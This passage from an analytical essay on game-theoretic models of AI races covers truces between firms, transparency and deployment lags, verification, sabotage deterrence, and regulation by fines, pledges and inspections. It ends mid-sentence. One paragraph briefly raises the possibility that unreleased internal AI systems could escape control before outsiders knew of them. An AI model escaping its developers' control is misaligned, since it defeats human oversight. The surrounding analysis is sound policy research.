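Now suppose that firms remain impatient and safety research speeds up from 0.5 to 0.9. A racing firm then pulls away from the threshold more slowly, and the effective hazard falls to about 0.26. Faster safety research helps here because firms that pace can now advance almost as fast as firms that race, which lowers the cutoffs even more, to 0.1 and 0.2. The hazard remains above both cutoffs, so again only pacing survives.

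However, faster safety progress cannot guarantee pacing. If the hazard rises by less than 4 for each unit of distance, always racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed. As safety approaches full speed, the growth that firms sacrifice by pacing and the danger of racing both shrink towards zero.

Gan finds the opposite effect on speed. When safety research becomes a quarter more productive, three racing laboratories raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 per cent, whereas at the old speed it would have fallen to 63. The laboratories use up part of the safety gain, much as the states in Stafford and colleagues' model do. Gan's laboratories have no truce to protect, because none can react to the others. The effect of safety research on the race may therefore depend on whether companies can see and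 respond to each other's choices.

### What each level of risk calls for

The three ranges suggest different policies, and the relevant risk in each is the one the companies themselves perceive. Below the lower cutoff, an agreement among companies would achieve nothing because they all prefer to race, so someone outside the industry has to change what they gain from speed.

Companies can choose to race even when the hazard is very harmful to everyone else. With g at 0.5, the lower cutoff corresponds to 5 per cent a year on the ten-year scale. A hazard that stayed just below this cutoff would create an almost 40 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. Firms in the model accept this risk because they lose only their profits, which they discount heavily. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took society's losses into account.

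Between the cutoffs, each company needs a reason to believe that the others will pace. A common starting date, an agreed measure of how fast safety is advancing, and public commitments could help. Heavy penalties are less important, since no company gains by leaving a truce if the others will then leave too.

Some industry leaders say they are in this position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. If both meant what they said, the model implies that their main problem is a lack of confidence in each other. Enforcement matters more if companies can hide their progress, because hidden progress makes a truce harder to sustain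 between the cutoffs.

Above the upper cutoff, companies need little enforcement, but this is the least safe conclusion to act on. The theorem rules out an equilibrium in which both firms race whatever happens, but not every risky path. Firms already far beyond the threshold may still keep racing. The conclusion also depends on companies recognising how great the danger is.

A government would have trouble telling which range applied. A constant hazard of 3 per cent a year leads to racing if g is 0.5 and to pacing if g is 0.9. Nobody has measured g, or how much of a company's profit growth depends on its speed. A government that wrongly assumed the highest range would leave companies to race, and one that wrongly assumed the lowest would impose rules that companies might have followed anyway. The first mistake is much worse if a disaster would harm the public far more than it would harm the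 companies.

### More than two firms

Several companies are close to the frontier, and a simple extension of the model, which Fudenberg and Koh do not make, shows what this might change. Suppose each rival's progress lowers a firm's profit at the rate β. When N firms race together, their profits grow at only α − (N − 1)β, so the lower cutoff becomes

(1 − g)(α − (N − 1)β),

while the upper cutoff stays at (1 − g)α. With α at 2, β at 0.5, g at 0.5 and a constant hazard, the range in which both racing and pacing are possible runs from 0.75 to 1.0 for two firms, from 0.5 to 1.0 for three and from 0.25 to 1.0 for four.

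Firms therefore have more to gain from a truce when there are more of them, because when all of them race, their gains on each other mostly cancel out. But a larger group also depends on trust over a wider range of hazards, and each firm has to trust more rivals. A pause at the frontier would also give followers time to catch up, so the number of companies that have to keep the truce could grow while it lasts.

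### Safety research that firms have to pay for

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold advances at the same speed whether firms race or pace. In practice, much safety research takes place inside the racing companies, where it competes with capability research for staff and chips. If racing slowed the threshold's advance from 0.9 to 0.5 in the earlier example, pacing would no longer be the only possible outcome. Racing would be possible again, and the neglect of safety would help keep it going.

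Firms might also leave safety research to each other, since a higher threshold benefits every company, including those that contributed nothing. A truce on speed could therefore hold while safety advanced more slowly than the firms would like, and they would need a second agreement on who pays for the research. A long pause would also bring less safety than the model assumes if researchers learn mainly from stronger systems.

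### If stopping is permanent

Firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can resume development whenever they like. *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. In that model, danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, so it ends once both firms have stopped. The results on trust that Import AI summarised come from *Racing to Ruin*.

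If firms can immediately see when a rival stops, the race always ends by a certain point. At that point, if a firm's equally capable rival has stopped, a little more progress would raise the firm's profits by a smaller proportion than the hazard it adds. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. The argument extends to more than two firms, because each firm that stops leaves the rest with the same choice until only one remains.

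Firms that watch each other closely can avoid an endless race and still stop much too late. In one example, a firm's progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.3, plus 0.5 from the market share it takes from an equally advanced rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. Both firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.8, after 3.5 units of time, when the cumulative risk of disaster is 78 per cent. If market shares were fixed, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, after one unit of time and a cumulative risk of 22 per cent.

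A failed attempt at restraint also leads to larger losses when stopping is permanent. The leader in the earlier example lost only 1.5 per cent because it could start racing again. In Tan's model, the irreversible step is deployment, so a rival cannot respond before the damage is done.

### If a lead can be decisive

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that gets ahead earns more but never wins outright, so its rival can always punish it by racing. This assumption fits companies that sell similar products better than states that fear military defeat. If a short lead were enough to disarm a rival, the punishment would come too late. A truce would then require each side to notice a breach and respond before the lead became decisive.

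*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how the time a follower needs to catch up might change during a pause between two countries. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because at first it gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's advances, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes. That gives the leader a year to discover and respond to a secret project.

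The time a follower needs to catch up starts at a year and shrinks as computing power grows during the pause. A follower that breaks the agreement after two years can catch up in 5.7 months. In Gan's main example, the countries can sustain the pause only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months, which holds for the first 18.9 months. That figure is only an illustration because it depends on assumed payoffs and monitoring costs. But it is far shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would halt frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

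The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do not face this deadline, because their maximum speed never changes. If two firms are level and can sustain pacing today, they can sustain it indefinitely. If computing power keeps growing, a truce may need limits on hardware or faster responses to a breach to last as long as the safety research requires. The problem is greater for countries of similar strength. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much compute, could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day of the pause.

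## What rivals can see, verify and sabotage

A truce lasts only if each side can notice a breach in time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more trouble keeping to a safe pace when they can hide their capabilities, but Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

These results concern different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong every team is and then choose their precautions once, so a team that learns the race is close can respond only by cutting its own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns what its rival is doing while it can still change its own speed. A firm has less reason to speed up if it expects its rival to notice and match it.

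### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Suppose there are two teams and neither knows even its own strength, so each has an even chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, where μ is again the highest capability a team can have. Winning instead of losing is worth hostility × s. But half the time the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, which costs x/2 on average. Gain and loss balance at

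s = μ / (2 × hostility), up to a maximum of 1.

A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of c / (1 + hostility), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the most risk. They seldom win, so the extra danger if they do win matters little to them. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, as described earlier. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster.

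| μ | Hostility | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but it is hardly a policy anyone could adopt. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that now train and test frontier models know much more about their own position, so the relevant comparison for them is between the last two columns. In that comparison, the paper's warning about information holds only in the lower half of the table.

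The difference comes from when teams cut corners. Teams that know only their own capability cut corners when they are weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. As μ rises, it soon becomes rare for both to be weak. Teams that know both capabilities cut corners when the two are close, which becomes rare more slowly.

### Races that luck can decide

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use the structure of Armstrong and colleagues' model with two states but add luck. The leader's chance of winning follows the same formula as in Roussel and colleagues' model, with m, the decisiveness of the race, replacing 1/σ. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 2, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 88 per cent if m is 20.

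More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether openness about capabilities makes the race safer. In the main example, with hostility at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, states that know each other's capabilities run a lower risk than states that know only their own if m is below 6, and a higher risk if it is above 6. Openness makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut their precautions drastically if they learn they are level. When luck matters a lot, even level states gain little by cutting safety, so openness reduces the risk on balance.

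This only weakly supports secrecy in decisive races. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent in this example, whether or not the states know each other's capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and found that the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, which spurred the United States to launch its own satellite four months later. Openness has the opposite effect on distant rivals. Both cases fit the model, but they and the paper's other two, South Africa's nuclear programme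 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, were chosen as illustrations and do not test it. In the missile race, the United States also responded by building more weapons, which is not the same as skipping precautions.

The race to build the atomic bomb suggests that decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. It spent heavily to speed up the work and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If AGI follows the same course, publishing capabilities would be most useful early on and could become harmful near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult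 to measure, so a government would struggle to tell when publishing had become harmful.

They also consider a race in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. If winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, and neither state knows its own strength, then at a hostility of 0.9 each chooses 45 per cent less safety than when only the winner's tests are dangerous, unless it was already at the maximum. Safety falls because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. The LessWrong post cites the danger from a losing project as a reason to stop racing, but in this model that danger makes states that race anyway less careful.

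Rivals may not disclose their progress even when openness would make everyone safer. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can lead firms to keep intermediate breakthroughs secret. AGI would offer an unusually large reward, so voluntary disclosure is likely to be less reliable in an AGI race than in other innovation races.

### Models that only their developer can see

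In their basic model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm sees its rival's speed immediately. They then add a deployment lag, L, between developing an AI model and releasing it. Until release, the rival cannot see the AI model, which neither earns money nor creates danger. A firm that breaks a truce can therefore race unnoticed for time L. If safety advances at half of full speed, a two-year lag lets the cheating firm build a lead equal to one year of racing, which the rival cannot close by racing afterwards.

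With a constant hazard λ above the safety threshold, secret racing is worth

(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first term covers the time when the rival still paces, and the other covers the race that follows. In the main example from the previous section, pacing is worth 0.4. At a hazard of 7.5 per cent a year, secret racing is worth 0.393 with a two-year lag and 0.412 with a four-year lag, so the truce survives the shorter lag but not the longer one. The next table gives the longest lag that a truce can survive.

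| Hazard per year | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None; firms race even if they see everything |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7.5% | 2 years 8 months |
| 9% | 6 years 1 month |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Transparency matters only between the two cutoffs, and it matters most near the lower one, where a truce is barely worth keeping. Even with a long lag, it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race, so transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

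There is good reason to think that internal models are ahead of public ones, but less evidence about how far. Fudenberg and Koh cite a pilot assessment from May 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. One example of the gap is the unreleased Anthropic model that worked out how to exploit popular software in April. A three-month lag would do little harm in the game-theoretic model, where it defeats a truce only at hazards between 5 and about 5.3 per cent a year. But the model's numerical example spreads the race over decades. If everything in it happened five times as fast, the same lag would defeat a truce in about a quarter of the range of hazards between the cutoffs, instead of 6 per cent of it.

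The model probably also understates the problem because it treats unreleased systems as harmless and useless until deployment. A company can use such systems to speed up its own research, and they could escape control before anyone outside knew they existed. A secret lead might therefore grow faster than it does in the model, and the danger would begin earlier.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR. Such a commitment shortens the lag only if the findings reach the rival or someone who will respond on its behalf. An evaluator who reported only to the company's board would leave its competitors as uncertain as before.

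### Waiting for the other side to stop

Faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until then, it keeps racing, which takes customers from the firm that stopped and prolongs the danger. In their example, two firms that would have stopped if they could see each other can race forever if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average. Shortening the delay does not rule this out if the average stays above 15.

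Now suppose, in the same example, that each firm also fears its rival may be irrational and never stop, and puts the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8 per cent. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together on a common date, because waiting for proof would take too long. If the average is between 0.56 and 2.3, each firm is tempted to wait for proof, so the common date fails and the firms always race. Below 0.56, a firm is willing to stop first because a rational rival would soon follow. A moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore prevent the firms from stopping together, although a larger one would let them stop without a common date.

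This trap arises only when firms deeply distrust each other. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational above about 12 per cent, faster news never produces the trap. Trust and monitoring can partly replace each other, but a slight increase in inspection speed does not always help.

### What inspectors would have to find

Inspectors verifying a pause would look for any frontier training, in secret or declared data centres. Pacing is harder to verify because inspectors have to tell permitted progress from progress that is too fast. They would need to know how capable the internal models are, how much computing power goes to capability research, and how far safety has advanced.

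Agreeing to slow down gives rivals more time to respond to cheating than agreeing to stop. Suppose two countries start level and a lead equal to six months of racing would be decisive. During a full pause, a country that races in secret gains a month of lead every month, so its rival has six months to discover this and start racing too. If both had agreed to advance at half speed, the cheater would gain only half a month of lead every month, and its rival would have 12 months. In either case, the rival has to both detect the cheating and make the political decision to respond within that time.

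Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that breakout, a dash for superintelligence from inside an agreement, would be too easy. He expects AI to speed up AI research so much that a lag of a few months could become permanent. In the example, if the cheating country progressed at three times the normal speed, the six months would shrink to two. A single hidden project could decide a race to superintelligence, whereas 50 hidden warheads would hardly change the balance under a nuclear treaty that leaves each side thousands.

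In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would have to look into both economic and military secrets. Nuclear weapons are easier to inspect because they need distinctive facilities, but countries can still partly hide their nuclear programmes. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without other countries realising how far it had got, although the United States was suspicious.

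Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. This could help with weapons treaties, but states could not use it to verify a pause in AGI development, because a civilian laboratory could also build AGI.

The best recent evidence in favour of verification is Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators. It shows that a company can admit outsiders without giving up frontier work, but not that China and the United States would admit each other's inspectors. Katzke and Futerman argue that imperfect verification could be enough, but their argument depends on assigning a low payoff to a state that races while its rival holds back. If a state could win in secret and then safely dominate its rival, even a small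 chance of missing a breach would be hard to accept.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

If inspectors cannot prevent a breakout, a rival might threaten to stop it by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state considering an aggressive bid to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and so would not try. The paper argues that sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this position.

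The payoff table from the LessWrong post shows what the threat requires. A state that holds back while its rival builds AGI expects to lose (1 − q)L + qC. If sabotage succeeds with probability z and costs the saboteur k, including the risk of war, carrying out the threat is worthwhile when

z × [(1 − q)L + qC] > k.

With q at 5 per cent, L at 10 and C at 90, the expected loss is 14. If sabotage succeeds with probability z = 0.6, it is worth up to 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, so the threat is credible if k is 4 but not if it is 10. Without the threat, racing against a rival that holds back was worth 5 in this example. If a sabotaged project leaves its owner with −5, racing under the threat is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the state does better by holding back.

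The size of the catastrophe, C, cancels out of the decision to race in Tan's model, but it matters to the decision to sabotage because successful sabotage prevents the deployment that would have endangered both sides. A catastrophe too large to deter a racer directly could still deter it indirectly, by giving its rival more reason to intervene.

The most serious objection concerns k. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that has plainly happened, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike first at a nuclear-armed rival over something the rival has not yet built. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), examines the proposal as a counterpart to mutual assured destruction. Covert sabotage would lower k, since the victim might not know whom to blame. But the same uncertainty weakens the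 victim's threat to retaliate, so covert attacks would be harder to deter, as Karl Mueller points out in Kreps et al.

A saboteur also has to judge whether a project is a bid for dominance. With the numbers above, sabotage is justified only if the saboteur puts that probability at more than 48 per cent. Leaders could misjudge this in either direction. Mueller stresses that leaders will act on what they believe AGI can do, even if a disarming strike is technically impossible. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that ambiguity before AGI is the main source of instability, and that a faster and more transparent race might reduce it. Transparency would make false alarms less likely, but a faster race would leave less time to check them. Miles Brundage also warns that speed leads developers to neglect safety.

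States can also protect their projects by hardening and hiding them. If this lowers z to 0.25, sabotage is worth 3.5, less than its cost of 4, and racing is worthwhile again. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a state reason to conceal what inspectors would need to see. A state could agree to leave its data centres exposed as a sign of good faith, but it would then have to trust its rival not to attack them without cause.

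Defenders can reply that sabotage is compatible with an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh note that Hendrycks et al. and the AI Futures Project both outline how the threat of attacks on data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. With an agreed limit, each side would know what would provoke an attack, and inspections would reduce the chance of an attack by mistake. The threat would still have to be credible in a crisis.

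In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without racing or limiting the pace of AI, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In the common notation, their strategy reduces L, the loss from coming second, which weakens the motives for both racing and sabotage. It does less to address the possibility that nobody can control AGI.

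### When both sides sabotage anyway

Deterrence by sabotage works only if states leave cooperative rivals alone, because a state that expects an attack whether or not it races gains no protection by holding back. In Root's model, the United States and China play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but both choose sabotage. The main disagreement between Root and Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore whether a state benefits from sabotaging a rival that is not seeking dominance.

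The threat of later punishment sustains cooperation in Young's repeated game. But Root finds that repetition, the prospect of "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the competition worse.

An example with invented numbers shows how a possible breakthrough can undermine cooperation that depends on the threat of punishment. Suppose each state gets 3 per round if both cooperate, 4 if it alone sabotages and 1 if both do, and values each round at 80 per cent of the one before. Lasting cooperation is worth 15, while sabotaging a cooperative rival and then facing mutual sabotage forever is worth 8, so the states cooperate. But if the first sabotage also brings a 30 per cent chance of a decisive lead, which is worth 50 in the next round and ends the game, its value rises to 18.8. Sabotage is then the better choice, because the attacker may win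 before it can be punished.

In Root's last extension, dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to other actors, could make cooperation possible after all. Suppose that in the example the decisive lead carries a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −100 to the attacker. The lead is then worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20, the surprise attack is worth 11.6, and both states prefer to cooperate.

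## When regulation helps and when it costs too much

A government cannot punish a rival state without risking conflict, but it can regulate companies in its own country and fine those that break the rules. These rules can also hold back useful work. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model this trade-off in *To regulate or not* and find that safety rules help only at intermediate levels of risk. If the risk is high, developers take precautions even without a rule, and if it is low, they all gain by skipping precautions. Whether AGI fits this pattern depends on who would suffer from a disaster and how much developers would gain by finishing early.

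### Developers that copy success

In most of the models discussed so far, players work out their best choice by reasoning about their rivals. Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which began in the 1970s with the study of contests between animals. Its players compare payoffs and tend to copy whoever is doing better instead of reasoning ahead. Successful strategies therefore spread.

Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers that race in pairs. A developer copies another with probability

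1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoffs)),

where the difference is the other developer's payoff minus its own, and β measures how strongly developers respond to success. With β at 0.1, a developer has an 88 per cent chance of copying one that earns 20 more, and a 50 per cent chance of copying one that earns the same. Now and then a developer also tries a strategy at random.

This is a reasonable description of companies that cannot predict the results of their choices but can see which competitors succeed. It fits AGI less well, because developers can copy success only after seeing how earlier races ended, and there may be only one race to AGI.

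### The two cutoffs

A safe developer in the model takes every precaution. An unsafe developer skips them and goes s times as fast, but with probability q it suffers a disaster that wipes out its own earnings. In a short race for a large prize, income along the way hardly matters. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to a developer that wins it alone at the safe speed. Two safe developers finish together and get 50 each. If a safe developer races an unsafe one, the safe one always loses and gets nothing, and the unsafe one expects 100 × s × (1 − q). Two unsafe developers each expect half that amount.

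Both developers are better off safe than unsafe if 50 is more than 50 × s × (1 − q), which means

q > 1 − 1/s.

To see which strategy spreads, suppose half the developers are safe and half are unsafe. A safe developer then gets 50 or nothing with equal probability, while an unsafe one gets either the whole prize or half of it, if it avoids disaster. Safe play earns more on average, and takes over more easily, if

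q > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two cutoffs are 33 and 78 per cent. The table gives one developer's expected payoff at four levels of risk.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 | Deadlock | Unsafe play |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 0 | 37.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe play |
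| 70% | 50 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 | Stag hunt | Unsafe play |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | Stag hunt | Safe play |

When the risk is 50 per cent, a rule that forces both developers to be safe raises their payoffs from 37.5 to 50. This risk lies between the cutoffs, in the range Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. At a risk of 20 per cent, the same rule is over-regulation because it lowers payoffs from 60 to 50. At 90 per cent, it changes very little because developers are already safe.

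At 70 per cent, two developers that trusted each other would both stay safe, since 50 is more than 45. Unsafe play spreads anyway because a safe developer gets nothing whenever it meets an unsafe one. A safe developer is more likely to get nothing in a larger race, where one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. The upper cutoff rises to 88 per cent with three teams and 94 per cent with five, while the lower cutoff stays at 33 per cent.

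The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han described earlier indirectly tests the upper cutoff. Its unsafe steps were also 1.5 times as long as its safe ones, yet players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, which is below the cutoff. This result is some evidence against the model, though the experiment did not reproduce the long process of copying through which safe play is supposed to spread.

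### How much is it worth to finish early?

Taken literally, the lower cutoff of 33 per cent would mean that safety rules do harm at most of the risks that experts attribute to AGI, which they put at 5 to 20 per cent. But the cutoff is this high partly because of how Han and colleagues value speed. They divide each developer's earnings by the time it takes to finish, so a developer that is 1.5 times as fast is credited with 1.5 times as much for the same prize. That makes sense if developers go straight from one race to the next and can win another prize in the time they save.

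If AGI is a single prize, getting it sooner is worth much less. Suppose a race takes six years with precautions and four without, and developers discount the future by 3 per cent a year. Finishing two years early makes the prize only 6 per cent more valuable. The cutoffs fall to about 6 and 69 per cent, so most of the range where rules did harm now falls in the dilemma zone. The lower cutoff would be higher if each year of delay did far more harm, for example because AGI would prevent many deaths.

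### Private and shared disasters

The cutoffs also depend on the assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues test this by letting the disaster take some or all of the other developer's earnings too. In a short race neither cutoff moves, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has no earnings to lose. They conclude that their results also hold for shared disasters. But their test covers only the loss of developers' earnings from the race, not harm to the public or any further harm to the developers.

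Suppose a disaster also does damage worth ten times the prize, or 1,000, and is equally likely whether one developer is unsafe or both are. If D is the damage as a multiple of the prize, safe play is better for everyone taken together when

q > (s − 1) / (s + D).

With s at 1.5 and D at 10, the cutoff is about 4 per cent. The upper cutoff depends on who bears the damage.

| Who loses from a disaster | Safe play is better overall above | Safe play spreads above |
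|---|---|---|
| The unsafe developer loses its earnings | 33% | 78% |
| Both developers lose their earnings | 33% | 78% |
| Each developer also loses 500 | 4% | 24% |
| The public also loses 1,000 | 4% | 78% |

If the public bears the damage, developers behave as before, but a rule is now worth having at any risk between 4 and 78 per cent. Liability can move developers from the last row towards the row above. Even if they pay for all the damage, they are still too reckless at risks between 4 and 24 per cent. A developer whose rival is unsafe faces the loss of 500 whatever it does, so the loss does not affect its decision, as in Tan's model.

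The argument against early regulation is therefore strongest when a product's failure would mainly hurt its maker, and it is weak for AGI if the danger is a loss of control that would ruin everyone.

### Long races and unnecessary caution

Han and colleagues also study races so long that the final prize hardly matters. Developers then earn mainly from the income in each round, and the main benefit of skipping precautions is saving their cost. In the main example, the market is worth 4 a round and precautions cost each developer 1. Two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 2 × (1 − q), where q is the risk, so both do better by playing safe when the risk is above 50 per cent.

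This cutoff is high because precautions use up half of each developer's income. If they cost 0.1 instead of 1, the cutoff would be 5 per cent.

In a long race, developers can be too careful. Some follow a conditional strategy, in which they start safe and then copy the rival's previous move. Han and colleagues' formulas imply that this strategy beats constant unsafe play once the risk exceeds 25 per cent. Between 25 and 50 per cent, developers therefore tend to play safe even though they would all earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

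Part of this result comes from an inconsistency. A conditional developer that meets an unsafe rival is itself unsafe from the second round on. The paper's description implies that it should then face almost the full risk of disaster, but the formulas set its risk to zero. With that corrected, the conditional strategy beats unsafe play only above 50 per cent, which is exactly the range where safety is better for both, and the unnecessary caution disappears.

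Monitoring can still produce too much caution. Suppose that inspectors catch an unsafe developer half the time, and that it loses that round's income when caught. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer earns 1.2 a round before accounting for the risk of disaster, while the rival earns 1.8, so safe play spreads at any level of risk. But at a risk of 10 per cent, two unsafe developers would each earn 1.35 under the same monitoring, compared with 1 each if both were safe. As in the short race, the lower income from safe play counts as a loss only if a disaster harms nobody else.

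### Fines, rewards and pledges

Regulators seldom know how risky a new technology is. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reviews several follow-up studies on finding rules that would work without this knowledge. One finds that punishing all unsafe play reduces it in the dilemma zone but also suppresses useful risk-taking when the risk is low. Han expects simple rewards for safe play to be inadequate too, because regulators have so little data.

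In the simplified short race above, a fine of the right size can avoid this problem. Suppose every unsafe developer pays a fine of 50, the amount each of two safe developers would earn. Safe play then spreads whenever the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is exactly when it is better for both developers. At a risk of 20 per cent, developers pay the fine and continue unsafe play, and at 50 per cent they switch to safe play. The regulator does not need to know the risk or the speed advantage, but it has to know the value of the prize and catch every violation. A reward of 50 for safe play would change behaviour in the same way, but the public would pay for it.

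If a disaster would also do 1,000 worth of damage to the public, the fine has to be about 83 when the speed advantage is 1.5. A regulator then has to estimate the damage, and the damage from a catastrophe is much harder to estimate than the prize.

Han and colleagues' other approach, from a follow-up paper that Han summarises, is to let developers choose whether to pledge to be safe, and to penalise only those that break a pledge. Suppose those who pledge are safe with each other and unsafe with everyone else. At a risk of 50 per cent, two developers that keep their pledges get 50 each, compared with 37.5 each for two that never pledged. Breaking a pledge yields 75, so a penalty above 25 is enough to prevent it. At a risk of 20 per cent, nobody pledges and each developer gets 60. Han reports that such pledges greatly reduce unsafe play in the dilemma zone and avoid over-regulation outside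 it.

Pledges work so well because the only people at risk are the developers who decide whether to pledge. If the public also stood to lose 1,000, a 20 per cent risk would give it an expected loss of 200, but the developers would still prefer not to pledge. A voluntary scheme is therefore much better at sparing companies unnecessary rules than at protecting the public from the risks they create.

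Another follow-up changes who copies whom. In the original model, every developer is equally likely to meet any other. Han reports that both the conflict between private and common interests and the need for regulation shrink considerably when a few developers have many connections and most have few. This version is more realistic in one respect, because a handful of prominent companies do influence the rest of the AI industry. But those companies are also the ones racing for AGI, and they may pay little attention to what smaller developers do.

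### When inspections cost money

In these models, the regulator punishes violations at a fixed rate, but a real regulator has a budget and decides whom to inspect. Suppose a developer gains 25 by secretly skipping precautions and pays a fine of 100 if inspected. An inspection costs the regulator 2 and, if it finds a violation, prevents harm worth 20.

The developer is tempted to cheat whenever the chance of an inspection is below 25 per cent. The regulator thinks an inspection is worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is above 10 per cent. If the developer always obeyed, the regulator would stop inspecting, and the developer would then start to cheat. In equilibrium, the regulator inspects 25 per cent of the time and the developer cheats 10 per cent of the time.

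Doubling the fine leaves cheating at 10 per cent, because the regulator responds to the stronger deterrent by halving its inspections. Halving the cost of an inspection cuts cheating to 5 per cent, as does doubling the harm that the regulator thinks it can prevent. The effect of inspection costs favours evaluators who work permanently inside a company, as at Anthropic, since each further check costs them little. A regulator that could commit in advance to a fixed rate of inspections would do better, because a rate slightly above 25 per cent would deter all cheating.

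### The White House accord

The United States chose a voluntary approach in 2026. On September 29, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems far beyond human ability.

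As Gan summarises the text, each company should have four layers of control:

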